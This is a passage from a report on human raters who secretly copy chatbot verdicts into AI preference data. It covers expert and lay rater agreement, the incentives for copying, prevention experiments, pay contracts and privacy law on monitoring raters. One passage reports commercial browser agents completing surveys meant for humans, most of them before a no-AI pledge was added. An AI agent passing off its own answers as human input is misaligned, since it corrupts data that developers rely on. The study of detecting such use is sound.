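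NVIDIA encouraged the raters to search the internet to check claims but prohibited language model tools. Following both rules is hard because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results. A rater looking up a date may read a model's account of the whole question.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five people judge each sample and kept the three labels that agreed most, dropping the sample if even those differed widely. After this filtering, the specialists and the general raters were almost equally consistent. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for programming and 0.896 for general questions. The paper attributes these high figures partly to strict recruitment and partly to the filtering. Neither would expose a rater who copies sensible choices from a chatbot. If two of five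 raters copied from the same chatbot, their matching labels would tend to be kept, and the label of an unaided rater who disagreed would be more likely to be dropped.

Expert panels can work quickly. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians compared answers from seven AI systems on 30 medical cases. Each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half for 1,000 yuan, or about 45 seconds and 8 yuan per comparison. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $1.20, near the bottom of the price range that Lambert gives for preference data in general. The physicians saw each case about four times on average, with different pairs of answers, so they didn't have to study it afresh each time, but 45 seconds would be far too little to compare two long answers on an unfamiliar subject.

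The hourly rate of about $95 is roughly seven times the $13.40 that crowd workers earned in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of AI answers that draw on retrieved documents. Its 1,645 judgments cost about 12 cents each, including fees and tax. The researchers then judged 30 pairs themselves, choosing ones that the crowd had found hard to decide. A developer could likewise pay experts to judge only the hard pairs, which are also the ones where an ordinary rater has the most reason to ask a chatbot.

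*MedSonor* paid its physicians a fixed sum, so finishing in 45 minutes would have doubled their hourly rate. Busy professionals may also value the saved time more than crowd workers do. The rating page hid the systems' names and varied the order of the answers, which protects against favouritism and position bias but does not affect whether raters use a language model.

### Does expertise protect the data?

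One reason to use expert raters is their knowledge. A cardiologist can recognize and overrule a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug, while a lay rater may accept it. But the cardiologist has to read the answers closely enough to notice the error. An expert who asks a chatbot first and only checks that its verdict looks reasonable will catch glaring errors but accept the chatbot's choice in every close call.

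Published estimates of model use come from crowd workers and survey participants, and there seems to be none for professionals paid to rate. Indirect evidence suggests that professionals may use models too. Cox reported that Mercor has removed contracted experts for using AI, and college-educated people in the Prolific survey were more likely than others to admit using a model. Some of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey used generative AI on it, although nobody had asked them not to.

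Many professionals also regard language models as a normal tool for this kind of work. In a study by Velutharambath and colleagues, two authors sorted 127 written answers into themes, and the language model Qwen did the same. The paper reports that they added two of Qwen's themes to the 26 they had found themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)* let its human annotators consult chatbots under written guidelines, the same year NVIDIA forbade the practice. An expert who has worked on both kinds of project may not take a ban for granted.

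A developer could measure how much experts use language models by randomly assigning half of a panel to rate in a supervised session and the other half to rate the same pairs remotely, as usual. If the remote group matched a reference model more often, the gap would give a rough estimate of model use. This comparison needs a large enough panel, and 20 physicians who each judge 50 pairs provide only 1,000 labels.

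Unusually high agreement within a panel can also be a sign that its members used language models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians and 12 language models chose a clinical action in 50 cases. Pairs of physicians agreed on 38–82% of cases, and pairs of models on 60–92%. The models' agreement is somewhat inflated because each model's decision was its most common choice in ten attempts, while each physician answered once.

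Language model use distorts expert ratings more than lay ratings when experts disagree with the models more than lay raters do. This happens in creative writing, where both groups have judged the same kind of pairs.

### Experts and lay readers on the same comparisons

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers and AI models for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The models received the same instructions as the writers, and in a second condition the researchers also trained a model on each author's complete works. Then 28 experts from leading American writing programmes and 516 college-educated lay readers from Prolific compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

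The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted model | Model trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Lay readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

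Experts and lay readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' excerpts. The experts also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for lay readers. Unlike lay readers, the experts liked an excerpt less the more confidently Pangram identified it as AI-written. Clichés explained about 16% of that effect.

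The experts' preferences may partly reflect loyalty to their own training. The judges had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. But they came to prefer the model's writing when a specially trained model removed the typical flaws, which suggests that they were judging the prose and not simply defending their profession.

Suppose raters copied some of their labels from a chatbot that prefers the AI excerpt 85% of the time. The 85% is illustrative, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of similar models. If 20% of the labels were copied, the experts' apparent preference for the prompted model's writing would rise from 27% to 39%, but the lay readers' only from 57% to 63%. If more than about 40% of the experts' labels were copied, the experts would appear to prefer the AI writing.

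Experts and lay people can also differ on safety. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered as itself, as a friend and as a therapist. As a friend, it more often endorsed the person's own account of events, such as who was to blame. As a therapist, it more often offered another way to see the situation.

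Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters identified, and they correctly ruled out endorsement 86% of the time. A developer relying on lay preference labels would therefore have little warning that a chatbot was encouraging people's worst interpretations.

Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, substantially agreed with the clinically trained raters. A lay rater who asked a chatbot might therefore have done better on this task than one who didn't. The agreement also means that a developer could not identify a clinician who copied a chatbot's answers by looking for disagreement with other clinicians. The task was to detect a behaviour defined in advance, which suits a model better than an open question about which reply is preferable.

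### When an expert's preference is the wrong target

Expert labels are most useful when the answer depends on facts or consequences that users can't see, and less useful when the product is meant to please users. A publisher who wants to know which novel people will buy should give more weight to the 516 lay readers than to the 28 trained writers, even though the lay readers hardly agree with one another.

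Experts and patients can also want different things from the same answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate chatbots' answers to medical questions. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The raters were few, and mostly young laypeople and junior doctors, so these results are only suggestive. A model trained only on physicians' choices could still give correct answers that patients can't follow.

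Sometimes there is no single expert opinion to aim for. The 25 physicians in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* had a kappa of 0.244, which reflects real differences over what matters most in a patient's care. In *MedSonor*, the two senior physicians agreed on 52.9% of shared comparisons, and the junior physicians agreed on 59.8%. If a developer buys one label per pair from such a panel, each label depends partly on which physician rated the pair.

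Low agreement can mean that the answers were close in quality rather than that the experts were careless. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines expert judgments of long research answers, found that agreement fell when the competing systems were close in quality and rose substantially when the researchers compared only a strong, a middling and a weak one. Agreement rates from different projects therefore can't be compared without knowing how similar the answers were. The experts' overall preferences also did not always match their own scores on separate criteria, and some experts were much more consistent than others.

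Selecting raters for agreement with the developer's researchers further narrows the range of preferences that the ratings represent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed mostly their contractors' preferences and their own, not human values in general. Databricks' Ghodsi made a similar admission about his workforce, which was mostly male and included very few doctors or musicians.

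## Pay, time limits, instructions and pledges

Most raters work at home unsupervised, so developers also try to make them less willing to use a chatbot. They can change the pay, the deadline, the length of the contract or the wording of the rules. These measures don't require examining anyone's computer, but they work only if they change what raters stand to gain or lose, or what they think is right.

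### What a rater gains and risks

A rater who thought only about money would copy a chatbot's verdict whenever

time saved × value of an hour > added chance of removal × loss if removed

The added chance is how much more likely a rater is to be removed for copying than for working honestly. A check that removed honest raters as often as copiers would give raters no reason to avoid copying.

Suppose a vendor pays $2 per pair, and a pair takes six minutes to judge unaided but two with a chatbot. The rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, so the four minutes saved are worth $1. Working unaided, the rater earns $20 an hour, $5 more than elsewhere. At 20 hours a week with ten weeks left, being removed from the project would cost the rater 5 × 20 × 10 = $1,000. The rater therefore gains by copying a chatbot's verdict if doing so adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of removal. Over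 a week of 200 copied pairs, that threshold amounts to about an 18% chance of removal.

| Situation | Gain per pair | Loss if removed | Weekly chance of removal needed to deter copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per pair, ten weeks left | $1.00 | $1,000 | 18% |
| $2.50 per pair, ten weeks left | $1.00 | $2,000 | 10% |
| $2 per pair, one week left | $1.00 | $100 | 87% |
| $1.50 per pair, any length | $1.00 | $0 | No chance is high enough |
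| $2 per pair, ten weeks left, chatbot saves 1.3 minutes | $0.33 | $1,000 | 6% |

A rater who earns no more on the project than elsewhere loses nothing by being caught, so the vendor's checks don't deter them. Short contracts also weaken deterrence. On a six-week project like the one Lambert describes, the loss from being caught would fall from $600 at the start to $100 in the last week. If raters reason this way, copying should increase towards the end of a project. A developer could test this by comparing how often labels match those of a reference model in the first and last weeks.

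Tight time limits make copying even more attractive. If the page allows three minutes for a pair that takes six to judge, an honest rater has to guess or give up the fee. Compared with giving up, copying earns $2 for two minutes of work, a gain of $1.50. The rater also has no honest income from the project to lose. Hourly pay removes the cash reward for finishing early, but using a chatbot still saves the rater the effort of reading closely.

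The last row of the table uses the time saving from a summarization task studied by Veselovsky and colleagues, in which people who admitted using a model took 21.9% less time. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model were no faster than the others, so the real saving may be small. But raters decide whether to use a model based on the saving they expect, and they may overestimate it.

In this example, on-site supervision would cost about 20 cents per label, or about 70 cents if the vendor also paid for an hour's travel to each four-hour session. A raise of 50 cents per label would fall between the two, but its effect on model use is unknown, while supervision directly prevents copying. Neither Veselovsky and colleagues nor Xu and Malkin varied the hourly rate. Xu and Malkin doubled the length of their Prolific survey while keeping pay at $15 an hour and found no increase in model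 use.

### The prevention experiment

The best evidence on instructions comes from an experiment that Veselovsky and colleagues, two of whom worked for Prolific, ran on the platform on 23 July 2023. They paid 720 people £10 an hour to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in at least 100 words, and randomly assigned them to nine versions of the task, which combined three forms of request with three levels of obstacle.

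Some people received no request about model use. Others received an indirect request for the "best human generated responses possible" and a summary in their own words. The direct request told people not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said the researchers would be monitoring for it, so it combined an instruction with a threat. The researchers also made model use harder for two groups. One group saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and the other had copying and pasting disabled. A third group faced no obstacle.

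The researchers measured model use in three ways. They trained a classifier, as in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study, and averaged the probabilities it gave. They also asked people afterwards whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect their pay or account. Finally, they counted near-certain cases, such as summaries finished faster than anyone could read and type, or pasted text with the extra blank lines that ChatGPT's website added.

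Each cell gives the classifier's estimate of model use, followed by the share of people who admitted it.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% / 15.8% | 21.5% / 10.4% | 24.1% / 4.9% |
| Indirect | 28.5% / 13.2% | 19.8% / 6.6% | 19.3% / 3.6% |
| Direct | 24.0% / 3.0% | 15.9% / 6.6% | 15.8% / 9.1% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. When each measure was used alone, the estimate fell to 24.0% with the direct request, 24.1% with copying and pasting disabled, and 21.5% with the image. Each version had about 80 people, so chance could explain any one of these smaller falls.

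Averaged across all nine versions, estimated use was about 6 points lower with the direct request than with no request, 7 points lower with pasting disabled and 8 points lower with the image. The indirect request lowered it by 2 points, the only effect that was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that requests and obstacles strengthened or weakened each other, so their effects roughly add up.

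About one person in six still appeared to use a model under the strictest versions. The classifier may have wrongly flagged some of them. In the researchers' earlier study on Prolific, it labelled 9% of summaries as machine-written even though the worker hadn't copied and pasted. It may also have missed people who heavily edited a chatbot's text.

People who received the direct request also kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms, which the researchers used to measure quality. The researchers suspect that these people avoided copying phrases from the abstract, even though the rules allowed it. A ban on language models might similarly make some preference raters avoid tools they are allowed to use, such as search engines.

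The obstacles would do little to prevent model use in preference rating today, because chatbots can now read images and disabling paste doesn't hinder a rater who only clicks. The direct request is easier to apply to preference rating, but many vendors already ban models. Their starting point is therefore closer to the experiment's 24.0% than to its 27.6%, although neither figure is an estimate of how many preference raters use models.

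### A ban can hide more use than it prevents

The direct request reduced admitted model use much more than it reduced apparent use. With no obstacle, the share who admitted using a model fell by about four-fifths, from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell by about an eighth. Before they answered, the people who had received the request also read that they would be paid even if the researchers had said they were monitoring AI use.

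The 3.0% who admitted using a model are only two or three people. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 people identified by the near-certain signs admitted it, which suggests that people under-report. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may make users more reluctant to admit using a model afterwards.

A vendor that bans models and then asks its raters whether they use them should expect a figure that is much too low. If fewer raters admit to using models after a new warning, that does not prove the warning worked.

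### Pledges and contract terms

Raters who sign a pledge commit to doing what the developer has requested. The idea predates chatbots. According to Xu and Malkin, Jacquemet and colleagues found that taking an oath could make people less likely to lie in an experiment. But using a chatbot isn't exactly lying. A rater who regards it as a normal writing aid may sign a pledge to give their own opinion and then use one without feeling they have broken it, so a pledge has to name the tools it covers.

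Xu and Malkin's request not to use AI included a pledge, but their groups of 50 were too small to show whether the pledge worked. If 8% of people normally use a model, a trial would need about 550 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%.

The pledge had a clearer effect on AI agents. The Claude and Perplexity browser agents completed 38 of 60 surveys without it and seven with it. With the pledge, Claude refused all 30 times, and in all seven surveys it completed, Perplexity chose the option stating that it could not guarantee to work without AI. An ordinary commercial agent might therefore stop a rater who lets it do the whole task, but the pledge gives no such protection against a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot.

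Vendors can also require raters to sign a statement after each batch that they made every choice without a model. The statement gives the vendor clear grounds for removing someone who is later caught, but it is weak evidence that raters complied, because a rater who has used a model must either lie or risk their pay. Most of the people Veselovsky and colleagues identified as using models denied it, even though their pay was guaranteed.

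Other contract terms also affect deterrence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that, of the two vendors that supplied its raters, Translated writes clear contracts that preserve raters' right to legal recourse, while Scale AI lists pay openly and has specialists review pay disputes. These descriptions come from a customer of both companies and don't measure any effect on model use. But a fair appeal process could strengthen a ban by letting only honest raters overturn their removal, which would widen the gap between their chances of removal and those of copiers.

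Raters who are caught using models also have to be penalized. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen suspected model use, 13 took no action against the workers, and seven withheld payment. Withholding a week's pay, $400 in the example, would raise a copier's loss from $100 to $500 even in the last week of a project. It would also take $400 from every honest rater the vendor wrongly accused.

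### Whether a warning prompts model use

Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the effect of warnings is hard to assess, and that a warning may make people aware of the behaviour it forbids or even prompt it. For example, a rater who had never thought of asking a chatbot might get the idea from the rule against it.

The prevention experiment gives little support to this worry. Estimated model use was lower with the direct request than with no request at every level of obstacle. When there was no obstacle, it was slightly higher with the indirect request than with no request (28.5% against 27.6%), but that difference is well within the margin of error.

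Only one result fits the worry. With pasting disabled, 9.1% of people who received the direct request admitted using a model, compared with 4.9% of those who received none. That is a difference of about three people, and the classifier's estimate was lower with the request (15.8%) than without it (24.1%).

Raters in 2026 are also much less likely to learn about chatbots from a warning than Prolific workers were in July 2023. A warning could still make using them for ratings seem common, as Rilla and colleagues caution. A developer could test this by warning a random half of new raters and comparing how often each half's ratings match a reference model's.

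### Paying raters by score

A developer can also try to encourage careful work through pay. Liu and colleagues, who proposed showing raters the same pair twice, use the results to set pay. The developer sees only how often a rater's two labels agree on n repeated pairs. As in the earlier formula, agreement rises with η, the share of pairs judged carefully, and with c = 1 − δ, the consistency of careful raters.

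They compare two kinds of contract. A binary contract pays a base sum plus a fixed bonus if the rater's labels agree on at least some set number of the repeated pairs. A linear contract raises the pay in proportion to the share that agree. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality directly, and the shortfall shrinks as it checks more pairs:

- binary contract: in proportion to 1/√(I n log n)
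- linear contract: in proportion to 1/(I n)

Here *I* measures how much one repeated pair reveals about the rater's care, and equals c²/(1 − c²η²) at the quality the company wants. Raising the number of repeated pairs from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to a quarter under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a binary one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

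The bonus does worse because it mainly rewards extra care near the threshold. Once a rater is fairly sure of passing, judging a few more pairs carefully hardly changes their chance of getting it. Under a linear contract, extra care raises expected pay at every level of quality. Earlier theory that favoured the bonus assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort.

Liu and colleagues prove these results mathematically and also use existing preference data, but they don't show how paid raters respond to either contract. The proofs also depend on careful raters being consistent. If c is 0.9 and the company wants 90% of pairs judged carefully, I is about 2.4. If all the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were careful, their 68% self-agreement would make c only about 0.36. That would lower I to about 0.14, and the company would need roughly 16 times as many repeated pairs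 for the same result.

The larger problem is that copiers can be more consistent than honest raters, so a bonus for consistency would pay them more. If a vendor repeats 40 pairs and pays $50 for at least 32 matches, an honest rater with the same 68% self-agreement would win the bonus about 7% of the time, while a copier whose chatbot repeats 89% of its verdicts would win it about 97% of the time. Copiers would earn about $45 more on average. Under a linear contract with the same $50 maximum, they would earn about $10.50 more.

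Both contracts therefore increase the gain from copying a language model unless the score gives no credit for copying. Paying raters by conditioned correlated agreement would come closer to removing that credit, but it would also underpay honest raters who share the model's taste.

Projects already use simpler forms of performance pay. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well search systems find expert-level text and images, paid annotators $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality, or roughly 12 cents for a ten-minute question. It also recommended a limit of ten questions a day to reduce pressure. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) hired two groups of four people for ten weeks at $15 an hour, and raised one group's pay to $18 after it worked quickly with good agreement.

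At 17 hours a week, that raise added $51 to each remaining week's pay, so losing the job would cost more. But people who used the same chatbot could also earn a raise for speed and agreement. Neither project collected preference data or had a comparison group on flat pay.

### Raters' own reasons

The expected-value comparison leaves out some of the reasons raters give for copying, such as fear of error, which can make copying worthwhile even when it saves no time. In the earlier example of a test with 20 known-answer pairs, a careful rater passed 92% of the time and a copier 99.9%. If failing meant removal and a loss of $1,000, the careful rater would lose about $80 on average and the copier about $1. A check meant to remove careless raters would then give an anxious, careful one a reason to consult a chatbot. Carol's account in *New Scientist* fits this pattern.

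A vendor could reduce this fear by letting raters retake a failed test, or by using the first failure for training. Either option would also give careless raters a second chance, but in that example a rater who guesses has only a 0.02% chance of passing each time.

Low pay and insecurity appear in several accounts, including Alice's in the same article. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) suggests that the insecurity of crowd work may lead people to use language models. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, two of the 127 written answers about the effects of model use said that it is less common when pay is fair, tasks are meaningful and people have enough time. These two opinions are weak evidence, and they come from researchers who pay for the work.

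Rules that change from one project to the next also weaken a ban. A rater may work on a project that permits chatbots and then on one that removes people for using them, and managers may waver between the two policies, as Bob's did in the *New Scientist* article. Raters who have seen colleagues use models without consequences will think removal is less likely than the vendor intends, and those who misunderstand which rule applies won't consider the risk at all. A developer can easily address this misunderstanding by stating the rule on the rating page.

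In the prevention experiment, people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. Younger people were also more likely to use it, by about two points for every ten years of age. Knowing that researchers were studying AI use among crowd workers made no significant difference. A reminder at the moment of rating may work better on habitual users than a larger penalty in the contract, though Veselovsky and colleagues didn't test this.

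## Privacy and labour law on monitoring raters

Putting monitoring in a rater's contract doesn't by itself make it lawful. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how companies collect and use personal data. It protects contractors as well as employees, and vendors outside the EU must follow it when they monitor raters inside the EU.

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to collect data about people, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and must tell them what it collects. High-risk monitoring also requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the dangers and safeguards. According to LégiSocial, a French employment-law site, the French regulator requires this assessment for constant monitoring of employees, if an employer can justify such monitoring at all.

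### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) adds rules for people who get paid work through apps and websites. Its preamble lists tagging among the small online tasks it covers. To count as a platform, a company must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organize individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A vendor that logs typing or scores raters automatically probably meets this definition, but one that relies entirely on human reviewers may not.

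The EU Platform Workers Directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by late November, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had found no country that had fully adopted the rules, so the three laws are either very recent or incomplete by a stricter standard.

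The European Commission can take countries that miss the directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in adopting a different directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of this directive, according to Human Rights Watch. Until a country adopts the rules, a rater there generally can't enforce them against a private vendor and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

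### Consent from people who need the income

Consent is one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data, but it counts only if people give it freely. If a vendor makes monitoring a condition of the work, a rater who refuses loses as much as one who is removed, $1,000 in the earlier example. Many of the Outlier workers in the study reported by La Nación relied on the platform for most of their income.

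According to the preamble of the European Union's directive on platform work, platform workers often can't refuse or withdraw consent without harming their contractual relationship, so platforms should not use consent as the legal basis for processing their data. A rater's consent to monitoring would be more believable if the vendor offered an equally paid alternative, such as rating in a supervised session, and let raters switch without penalty.

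Vendors will therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the purpose must outweigh the intrusion on the worker. Checking that people made the ratings a developer paid for is a genuine purpose. Necessity is harder to show for a check that often misses chatbot use. Counting window changes, for example, missed nearly half of the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey, so a vendor would have a weak case for removing raters on that basis.

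### Keystrokes and idle time

A keylogger records everything a person types on a computer, including passwords and private messages. In 2013 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said employers could not justify one without a strong security need, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A page script that records typing only in the rationale box collects much less. The vendor can compare the number of key presses with the length of a rationale without storing which keys the rater pressed.

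The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's disability, health or emotional state. A vendor therefore couldn't analyse typing logs to guess which raters use a screen reader, even to avoid wrongly flagging them. It could let raters volunteer this information, although the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, larger companies don't need a legal ground before they collect data, but the collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Since January 2023, job applicants, employees and contractors have had the right to see, correct and delete much of the data these companies hold about them. The Act counts typing rhythms as biometric information if they contain identifying information.

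A French case about warehouse workers gives the clearest guidance on activity logs. Amazon's handheld scanners recorded when workers were inactive, and the CNIL fined the company €32 million in December 2023. According to the Law Society of Ireland, the CNIL objected that workers had to justify every interruption and that Amazon already had many other indicators. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed the CNIL's finding on the indicators and cut the fine to €15 million. The court considered the indicators necessary for Amazon's legitimate interests and not excessively intrusive, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026).

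PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the idle-time indicator recorded only scanner inactivity longer than ten minutes. Another indicator flagged two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, and the court accepted it because Amazon used it to find storage errors, not to make people work faster. A vendor could make a similar argument for flagging raters who choose between two long answers in three seconds. An idle-time alarm is harder to defend, because a rater who is reading carefully can appear idle.

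Amazon still lost on storage because it kept all the indicators for 31 days and could not show why it needed each of them for that long. A vendor could justify keeping labels and match rates for weeks, because it can take more than a week's labels to detect a rater who copies only some of them. That reason would not justify keeping a month of detailed keystroke records.

### Screenshots

In December 2024 the CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000 for monitoring staff with methods similar to those some vendors use. The software, Time Doctor, recorded periods of 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity and regularly took screenshots of home workers' computers, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the software also timed visits to websites the company had classed as productive or unproductive. The CNIL found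 the monitoring disproportionate and the company's explanation to staff inadequate.

HR Policy Global's *GDPR* reports the company's defence that it had told employees about the software orally, that they could record their hours by hand instead, and that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks. The CNIL still fined the company. It found that the company had used the software from September 2021 to October 2022, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

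The decision does not make every screenshot unlawful. The CNIL judged the company's tools together, and the company also filmed and recorded sound continuously in its offices. But Insightful, which Mercor uses, also combines screenshots with records of working activity, so a vendor with raters in France would have to show why it needs both. A screenshot of only the rating page would reveal less than one of the whole screen, but it would lose most of its value as a check on model use because it would not show a chatbot in another window.

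The directive would also bar platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' private conversations, or to collect any data when people are neither working nor offering to work. A screenshot tool that captures a message to a friend, or keeps running after the rater has stopped working, would risk breaking these rules.

### Webcams and emotion recognition

French authorities have condemned continuous filming more consistently than any other monitoring practice. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports penalties against 16 organizations in 2025 over video surveillance of employees. It treats permanent filming as a breach unless exceptional circumstances, such as a specific security problem, justify it. The government site Service-Public.fr says it is illegal to require home workers to keep their cameras on all day, except in rare, justified cases.

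Office work isn't in itself an exceptional circumstance that justifies constant filming. Bloomberg Law's *French Company Fined for Constant Employee Video Surveillance* (2019) describes a €20,000 fine against a translation company that constantly filmed staff at their workstations. Recording sound or hiding the camera makes a breach more likely. The CNIL fined the department store Samaritaine €100,000 over hidden cameras that also recorded conversations. According to datenschutz notizen, the store had done no impact assessment.

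A vendor could more easily justify brief supervised sessions for a sample of labels than filming raters for their whole working week. At 80 pairs an hour, 50 raters working half an hour each could produce the 2,000 supervised labels for the baseline in the earlier example.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Proctoring software that rates how nervous someone looks on video would break this ban, but software that only checks whether a second person is in the room would not. The Platform Work Directive goes further and bars platforms from automated processing of any data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

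The AI Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate people's performance or behaviour in a working relationship, or help decide whether to end their contracts. An AI-text detector that a vendor uses to remove raters would probably fall into this class. The obligations include human oversight and telling workers before using the system on them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

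### Face matching

The GDPR forbids companies from processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. That consent must also be freely given, so a vendor that makes a face scan a condition of work may not be able to rely on it. The noyb complaints about Outlier's checks may lead regulators to clarify this.

The European Union's directive lets a platform compare a rater's selfie with an image the same person supplied earlier, if other law permits it, but bans searching a database of many people's faces to find out who someone is. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, so a vendor couldn't use such a search to catch a removed rater who applies again. The directive supports checking whether a rater is the account holder, since its preamble describes reliable identity checks as key and mentions people renting out verified delivery accounts.

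Illinois has the strictest American law on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to publish a deletion schedule, tell people in writing why it is collecting a scan of their face geometry and for how long, and obtain a signed release. An employer may require the release as a condition of employment, which is almost the opposite of the EU's position on consent. The company must delete the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

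People can sue under the Act for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation. A vendor that negligently scanned 500 Illinois raters without a release could owe $500,000.

### When software removes a rater

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human involvement, give their side and contest the result. A vendor that automatically closes an account because of a detector score must provide for these rights.

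A vendor can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each removal, but the approval has to be more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, finding that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

The directive requires platforms to have a human make every decision to suspend or end an account. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and protection from punishment when they do. But the right to written reasons covers only decisions that an automated system made or supported. A rater might have no right to reasons under the directive if the reviewer relied on punctuation and instinct, as some reviewers on OpenAI projects seem to, although national dismissal law may provide one.

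California will apply similar rules to larger companies from 1 January 2027. If technology fully or largely replaces human judgment in hiring or removing a worker, including a contractor, the company must give notice beforehand. It must also let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

### Employees or contractors

Most vendors treat raters as independent contractors, who usually have no protection against unfair dismissal and no right to a minimum wage. Under the EU Platform Work Directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, courts and authorities must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that for contracts that existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

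A vendor that records when raters work, takes screenshots and decides which tools they may use is creating evidence that it controls them, which can support a claim that they are employees. Rules on quality alone are weaker evidence, because customers also set standards for genuinely independent contractors. Some countries already had their own presumptions of employment. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* cites Spain's, from 2021, and Belgium's, from 2023.

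California's "ABC test" also puts the burden of proof on the hiring company. To treat someone as a contractor, the company must show that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition is difficult to meet for a vendor whose usual business is supplying ratings. Former workers sued two vendors, Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as contractors. A ruling on one vendor's working arrangements would not settle the status of every rater.

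### Raters in Kenya

The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect someone in Nairobi who rates answers for a European developer. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR and also applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. To decide whether someone consented freely, authorities must consider whether the company made a contract conditional on consent to the use of data it did not need. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the company must tell that person in writing, and they can ask for a new decision that doesn't rely on software alone.

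Enforcing employment rights against a foreign developer is harder because raters often work through a local vendor. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that people who had moderated Facebook content for a contractor, Sama, could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether Meta was liable. Those moderators had contracts in their own names, unlike Kenyans who work on rented accounts. If the vendor bans the account holder, the person renting the account loses access and would have trouble proving any relationship with the vendor.

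An international treaty could eventually narrow these differences. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work in June 2026. The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### Challenging a wrongful removal

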